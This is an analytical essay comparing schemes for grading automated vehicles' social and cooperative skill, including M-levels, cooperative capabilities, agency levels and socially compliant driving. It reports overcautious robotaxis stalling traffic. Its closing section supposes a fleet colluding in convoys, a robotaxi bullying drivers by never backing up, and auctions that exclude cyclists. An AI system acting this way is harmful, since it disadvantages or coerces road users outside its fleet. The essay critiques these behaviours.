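The closest counterpart to J3016 is a scale of "multi-agent learning levels," or M-levels. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *SMARTS* "with a nod to" the SAE standard. SMARTS is a simulator in which driving software can learn among other agents, where an agent is anything that makes its own driving decisions.

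Zhou and colleagues were responding to Level 4 cars that slow down and wait whenever an encounter gets complicated. They blame this caution for most of the crashes involving automated cars in California in 2018. In 57 percent of those crashes, another car hit the automated one from behind, and in 29 percent another car sideswiped it. As with the crash data that Razdan cites, these percentages do not show why the collisions happened. Better evidence supports the complaint that the cars are too cautious, including reports that Waymo cars held up traffic on small roads until drivers passed them illegally.

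| Level | How the driving software learns |
|---|---|
| M0 | It does not learn. Engineers write its rules and adjust them by hand. |
| M1 | It learns from its own experience, without coordinating with other learners. |
| M2 | It also learns to model other road users, such as how likely a driver is to yield. |
| M3 | Several agents exchange information while they learn, then drive independently. |
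| M4 | Agents in one place, such as an intersection, learn to reach an equilibrium. |
| M5 | Agents learn how their local choices affect traffic elsewhere. |

M4 and M5 rely on ideas from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Two cars meeting on a narrow street have two such equilibria: the northbound car goes while the southbound car waits, or the reverse. If both wait, either could gain by going, so a standoff is not an equilibrium. Cars that had learned to reach an equilibrium together would avoid standoffs with each other, but might still settle on the worse of the two orders.

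M5 addresses this with the "price of anarchy," which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Suppose one car is waiting at one end of the street and four at the other. Each car takes 9 seconds to get through, and cars in a line follow 2 seconds apart. If the single car goes first, the four wait 9 seconds each, or 36 seconds in total. If the four go first, the single car waits 15 seconds. Both orders are equilibria if the line moves as a group, so the price of anarchy is 36/15, or 2.4. If the single car were an M5 car, it would learn to let the four go first.

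The M-levels rank training methods by how ambitious the learning is, but a more ambitious method does not guarantee better driving. An M0 car with well-written rules could handle a narrow street more smoothly than an M3 car that learned badly. As with J3016, the level depends on how engineers designed the system. A road test could not reveal it, so an assessor would have to inspect the training process.

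Results from the same paper show that the two kinds of order are only loosely connected. Zhou and colleagues tested several learning methods in three simulated scenes. In PPO, each car learned separately, which matches the definition of M1. In MADDPG, cars used information about each other during training but drove independently afterward, which matches M3. The table gives averages over ten runs with other simulated traffic present.

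| Scene | PPO: collided | PPO: finished | MADDPG: collided | MADDPG: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way road | 25% | 75% | 13% | 87% |
| Double merge | 2% | 98% | 17% | 80% |
| Intersection without signals | 50% | 45% | 30% | 70% |

In the double merge, cars enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and have to weave past each other to leave on the opposite side. Zhou and colleagues had used this scenario to explain the M-levels, but in this test the method that fits M1 did much better than the one that fits M3. Although ten runs are too few to settle which method is better, they show that an M-level should not be used in place of a test result.

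The paper also lists measures of conduct, including how often a car gives way and overtakes. These would come closer to testing interaction, but Zhou and colleagues do not tie them to the levels, and neither measure has an obviously correct value. For example, the hypothetical robotaxi gave way when the human driver waved it through, and it should not have.

The M-levels cover other road users but not the passenger. From M3 up, they mostly describe road users that learn together, but the driver who waved the robotaxi through took no part in its training. The robotaxi is at M3. Training it toward an equilibrium with copies of itself would raise it to M4, but it could still fail to move when a human driver waved it through. To reduce this problem, SMARTS includes a "Social Agent Zoo," a growing collection of simulated drivers, some based on recordings of real driving.

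In 2020, Zhou and colleagues placed most research on automated driving at M0. *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (2022) places a significant number of multi-agent learning algorithms at M3 or M4. It describes M5 as hard to reach because most traffic scenes are games with a very large number of players.

### Four capabilities for cooperation

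Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, ask what any agent needs in order to cooperate, whether it is a person, a machine or an organization. They define problems of cooperation as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They name four capabilities that help, and use self-driving vehicles as one of their two main illustrations. (The other is preparing for pandemics.)

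| Capability | Example from Dafoe and colleagues | On the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Judging whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car | Recognizing that the oncoming driver is giving way |
| Communication | Reading a police officer's wave, or showing why the car is standing still in a parking lot | Moving out promptly to show that it accepts |
| Commitment | Assuring a driver who makes room that the car will keep moving and not stay in that driver's lane | Staying in a gap until the other car has passed |
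| Institutions | Setting a congestion charge that makes drivers better off overall | Following a shared custom or a priority sign |

Commitment is the least familiar of the four, and Dafoe and colleagues give another example that shows why it needs its own heading. A driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass, but one of them might take the space. The drivers behind need a way to make a believable promise that they won't take it. Better perception would not help, because the waiting driver already understands the situation, and a clearer signal would not help much, because anyone can signal that they only want to get by.

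The paper lists these capabilities as categories but does not grade them. A vehicle might be good at understanding and poor at commitment, and the paper gives no way to weigh one against the other. It also has no tests for them, though Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to develop training environments in which cooperative capabilities can be measured. A tester could start by writing behavioral competencies for each capability. To test understanding, for example, the tester could have human drivers give way to a robotaxi 100 times at different places and count how often it recognized the offer.

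Institutions would be the hardest to score because they belong to a population of drivers. One robotaxi can follow a first-come, first-served custom but cannot create one alone. The copies in the simulation created their own institution, which failed on the street because the human driver did not follow it.

Other road users are central to this proposal, since cooperation by definition involves the welfare of more than one party. The robotaxi does badly by its standards because it misinterpreted the driver's intention and, by standing still, gave the driver no indication of what was wrong.

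### Ratings centered on the passenger

Communications of the ACM's *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle as Smart as You Expected?*, an opinion article with data from January 2021, proposes profiling vehicles by three quotients:

- Intelligence quotient (IQ): how well the vehicle detects and identifies things, analyzes risk and reacts.
- Ethical quotient (EQ): how it decides what matters, including how it distributes harm in an emergency, whether it would break a traffic rule to save a life, and how it weighs speed against pollution.
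- Adversity quotient (AQ): how it copes with abnormal conditions, such as a lost internet connection, a bad road surface, a driver who ignores the rules or a cyberattack.

Separating detection from risk analysis is useful. According to the article, some vehicles could identify cyclists' hand gestures but could barely judge the danger of a nearby kangaroo, because a kangaroo in mid-hop can appear farther away than it is. Similarly, the robotaxi detects the oncoming driver perfectly but misjudges them.

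However, the article has no clear place for this failure. Its IQ steps go from seeing a hazard to avoiding it, and a driver who is giving way is not a hazard. EQ covers pedestrians and other people outside the vehicle mainly as possible crash victims, and working out who goes first is not an emergency. AQ comes closest because it includes adjusting to unexpected behavior, but pulling in to let someone through is ordinary driving.

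The article provides no test, scoring rule or comparison group for its three quotients, although the word "quotient" suggests a score like IQ, which psychologists scale so that the average person scores 100. It also says that the quotients cannot replace each other and that the framework is not meant to label any vehicle inferior. The framework is therefore a three-part profile, and someone would still have to devise measurements for each part.

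The article defines smartness as meeting the expectations of a vehicle's users. Users may well expect their car to treat other people decently, but when their interests conflict with other people's, this definition favors the owner or paying passenger.

*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) sketches five levels of agency for vehicles. It distinguishes autonomy, which is carrying out tasks without outside control, from agency, which includes interpreting goals, weighing alternatives and dealing with others. Large language models have made these abilities much more practical in cars.

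| Agency level | What the vehicle does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-agentic | Follows fixed rules | Basic cruise control |
| 1, context-aware responder | Adapts to traffic and weather | Rerouting around congestion |
| 2, dialogic | Interprets a person's general request | Responding to "take me to a quiet place" |
| 3, adaptive | Clarifies goals and explains plans in conversation | Explaining a detour and offering alternatives |
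| 4, ethical, social and reflective | Forms some goals of its own and takes account of social norms | Booking its own repairs and reporting road damage to the city |

Yu and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as separate axes of a grid with nine types, so a car that a human drives could still have high agency. This improves on a single scale from "less advanced" to "more advanced." They say higher levels are not inherently superior, because more agency also brings risks such as manipulation and loss of human oversight.

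In a second table, Yu and colleagues rate six capabilities at each level, and none declines as the level rises. Real vehicles may develop less evenly, and there is no rule for grading a car that converses very well but has no ethical reasoning. The two tables are also slightly inconsistent. Natural language first appears at Level 2 in one and Level 1 in the other, and ethical reasoning first appears at Level 4 in one and Level 2 in the other. Yu and colleagues call the levels illustrative, and at present no test could reliably assign a vehicle to one.

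Most of the examples concern the passenger. Even "negotiates" at Level 3 refers to stops and shared rides. People outside the vehicle appear mostly in discussions of emergencies, such as when a vehicle notices that a pedestrian shows signs of heart trouble and calls for help. That would be valuable, but it is a different skill from settling who goes first. The robotaxi qualifies for Level 3 because of its conversation with the passenger, even though it is confusing the driver in front of it at the same time.

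### Socially compliant driving

*Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' social expectations in situations such as merging or crossing an intersection without traffic signals. Those expectations include local customs and informal rules.

One proposal for socially compliant vehicles began with a literature review, in which researchers screened 1,553 records and selected 68 studies. Only two of the 68 appear under "bottleneck" in the review's list of driving situations, so there is little research on narrow streets even in this field. The researchers then interviewed ten experts about the limits of current vehicles. Among other complaints, the experts said the vehicles were too cautious and could not recognize that a driver who waves or slows down may be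 giving way. Finally, the researchers designed a model of what a socially compliant vehicle needs and asked other experts to evaluate it.

The model adds several parts to the usual sequence of sensing, deciding, planning and acting:

- Social decision-making, which takes account of customs, signals and other drivers' styles.
- A separate safety check on every planned action.
- A balance between the vehicle's own benefit and that of the traffic around it.
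- Mutual adaptation between the vehicle and human drivers.
- A memory of past encounters.

Mutual adaptation matters because people learn how automated vehicles behave. If drivers on the narrow street learn that the robotaxi doesn't move when they wave it through, some will stop giving way to it. A vehicle that adapts would detect this and take its turn more assertively. Local drivers would then adapt again, so a rating from the robotaxi's first month might no longer be accurate in its second year.

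In the survey, 90 experts rated nine capabilities from 1 (least needed) to 7 (strongly needed). They rated anticipating what other road users will do highest, with an average of 6.29, followed by balancing several objectives (5.76) and managing trade-offs between the vehicle and others (5.61). All nine averaged above 4.8. Of six capabilities, the experts considered adapting to local culture and norms the hardest to express mathematically. Most respondents came from Europe and China, and only one lived in the United States.

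These numbers measure how much experts want each capability, and no vehicle received a score. Dong and colleagues offer a design model without levels or a pass mark, but their definition is the clearest one for judging the robotaxi, which fell short of it by not doing what the oncoming driver reasonably expected. The robotaxi showed both the excessive caution and the inability to read a wave that the ten experts described.

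A social grade would need evidence from the people who encounter the vehicle. One possible source is the *Prosocial Scale*, a questionnaire on how considerate road users appear to others, which researchers developed with an online survey of 318 people. It applies to both human road users and automated vehicles, so the two can be compared. But it treats yielding the right of way as prosocial, so a bystander might rate the waiting robotaxi as kind. A tester would also need to measure whether people understood the vehicle and got through, which the four domains of Scarì and colleagues include. eDriving summarizes a study that found existing tests (simulations, road trials and monitoring in service) poorly suited to detecting flaws in social driving.

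### Different verdicts on one robotaxi

| Proposal | Verdict on the robotaxi | What would improve the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M-levels | M3 | Training with its copies toward an equilibrium |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Weak understanding and communication | Recognizing the offer and visibly accepting it |
| Communications of the ACM | Probably good on all three quotients | Better sensing or resistance to cyberattacks |
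| Yu and colleagues | Agency Level 3 | Setting some goals of its own, such as booking repairs |
| Dong and colleagues | Not socially compliant in this encounter | Meeting the driver's expectation that it would go |

The robotaxi's company could earn a higher M-level and a higher agency level without changing anything for the driver who waved. It could also lower both levels while improving how the robotaxi deals with oncoming drivers. Suppose its engineers replace the learned software with hand-written rules, including one that makes the robotaxi go when an oncoming car has pulled in and stopped, and remove the voice assistant to save money. The robotaxi would drop from M3 to M0 and probably from agency Level 3 to Level 1.

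Both scales are right about this robotaxi, but it would be a mistake to use either number as a guide to how it behaves toward people in the street. A researcher choosing a training method might want to know its M-level, and a passenger with poor eyesight might care a great deal about how well it converses.

### One grade or a profile

People who are not engineers need a short rating. According to Traffic Technology Today, the UK's Intelligent Transport Society created an A–F scale of connection and cooperation to mirror the SAE levels, so that non-technical readers would know what services to expect from a new vehicle or smartphone. Like J3216's cooperation classes, the scale covers connected technology rather than social skill. A city comparing two robotaxi companies has a similar need for a single grade, which would let it set a threshold and track progress from year to year. A long profile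 also lets each company advertise its best score and omit the others.

Social skill is hard to grade because it depends on the partner. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems*, explain this with rock-paper-scissors, which is non-transitive: each choice beats one other and loses to another, so none is best. They argue that real-world problems often combine a part in which some strategies are simply better than others with a part in which strategies beat one another in a cycle.

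Something similar can happen when three robotaxis meet different kinds of drivers. The table gives invented average delays on a narrow street, in seconds.

| Oncoming driver | Robotaxi A | Robotaxi B | Robotaxi C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant learner | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Assertive taxi driver | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Bus driver | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Robotaxi A is faster than B with two of the three drivers, B is faster than C with two, and C is faster than A with two. Grading by average or worst result does not break the tie, because each robotaxi averages 10 seconds and has a worst result of 15 seconds.

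Each robotaxi can be given a single grade once the mix of oncoming drivers on a street is specified. If half of the drivers are in buses and a quarter are in each of the other groups, the average delays are 10 seconds for A, 11.25 for B and 8.75 for C, so C is best. If half are learners instead, A is best. A single grade would be enough to identify a fourth robotaxi that took 30 seconds with everybody, because it would come last on any street.

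Driving customs also vary by place. Yang and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh Left," in which a few cars turn left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. In other places, drivers expect left turns when the light is yellow or has just turned red. A vehicle that has learned only one custom could be courteous in one city and dangerous in another, and a national grade would average its performance in both.

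A single score for different skills can also hide failure in one behind strength in another. Suppose a regulator weighted nine capabilities by their ratings in the survey by Dong and colleagues. A vehicle with full marks for eight and none for anticipation, which experts considered most important, would still score about 87 percent. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum in each capability, but it would then still need a separate score for each one.

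Whoever assigns the grade also influences what it rewards. Dong and colleagues describe a study by Joo and Kim in which people rated software that minimizes total harm in a crash as more ethical, but had more trust in software that protects its own passengers and were more willing to pay extra for it. A grade based on customer satisfaction could therefore reward a vehicle for prioritizing its passengers over everyone else.

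Some descriptions of interaction cannot be turned into grades, because they distinguish types and ranking those types would add nothing. *Relational Archetypes* (2026) describes how people and automated vehicles relate by their influence on each other, the alignment of their goals and who has control. It says that one encounter could plausibly fit all four of its modes at once.

A short profile is the better choice for social competence if it specifies the place and the road users. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) offers a precedent. It treats the SAE level as a "level of responsibility" and adds the vehicle's operating conditions and technical maturity, because vehicles at the same level differ so much in both. A social profile could separately rate how well a vehicle interprets other road users' behavior, makes its own intentions clear and settles who goes first, with each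 measured with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in a particular city. For the public, the city could combine these ratings into one grade for its own streets and publish the weights.

### Cooperative skill as a means of harm

A vehicle that scores well on cooperation can still leave some road users worse off. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents can cooperate at the expense of those they leave out, as companies do when they agree to fix prices. On the narrow street, robotaxis from one fleet could close up into a long convoy whenever a human driver was waiting at the other end. Each robotaxi would save a few seconds, but the human would have to wait for the whole convoy to pass.

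New institutions can exclude people too. *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2017), a review that argues for giving vehicles a "social brain," describes a system in which vehicles that need the same stretch of road bid for it in an auction, partly according to how useful the space is to them. Two equipped cars could use this system to settle efficiently who goes first on a narrow street, but a cyclist with no transmitter could not bid, however urgent the trip.

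Cooperative skills can also serve coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from others through threats or force. An agent that understands people well also understands their weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. If everyone in the neighborhood knew that a robotaxi would never back up, oncoming drivers would back up for it even when they had arrived first. The robotaxi would understand other drivers very well, communicate clearly and commit firmly, but it would use these skills to bully them.

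A grading scheme could not penalize all firmness, because cooperation sometimes depends on it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of legal contracts, which people trust because breaking one brings a penalty. A robotaxi that yields to everyone encourages drivers to take its turn, so it may occasionally need to refuse to yield to keep drivers taking turns.

They reply to these worries with the hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, and they give three arguments for it. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, as when two chess players both train and keep roughly the same balance, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, larger cooperative groups seem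 to have been more effective than smaller, parasitic ones in both evolution and history, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

The historical argument is the weakest, since effective groups have often treated outsiders terribly. The argument about canceling out is better, but it requires both sides to improve. Two competing robotaxi fleets might check each other, but a pedestrian could not check a fleet, because the company can improve thousands of vehicles overnight while the pedestrian stays the same. The hypothesis covers only widely shared gains, so this does not refute it, but it offers little reassurance about streets where only one company's vehicles improve.

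Dafoe and colleagues do not settle when the harms outweigh the benefits, but they suggest looking for skills that favor cooperation over coercion. For example, agreements that bind several parties may be safer than commitments that one party makes alone. They also ask whether researchers could build tests of an AI system's tendency to coerce. Such a test could count how often an oncoming driver who reached a narrow street first backed out of the robotaxi's way.
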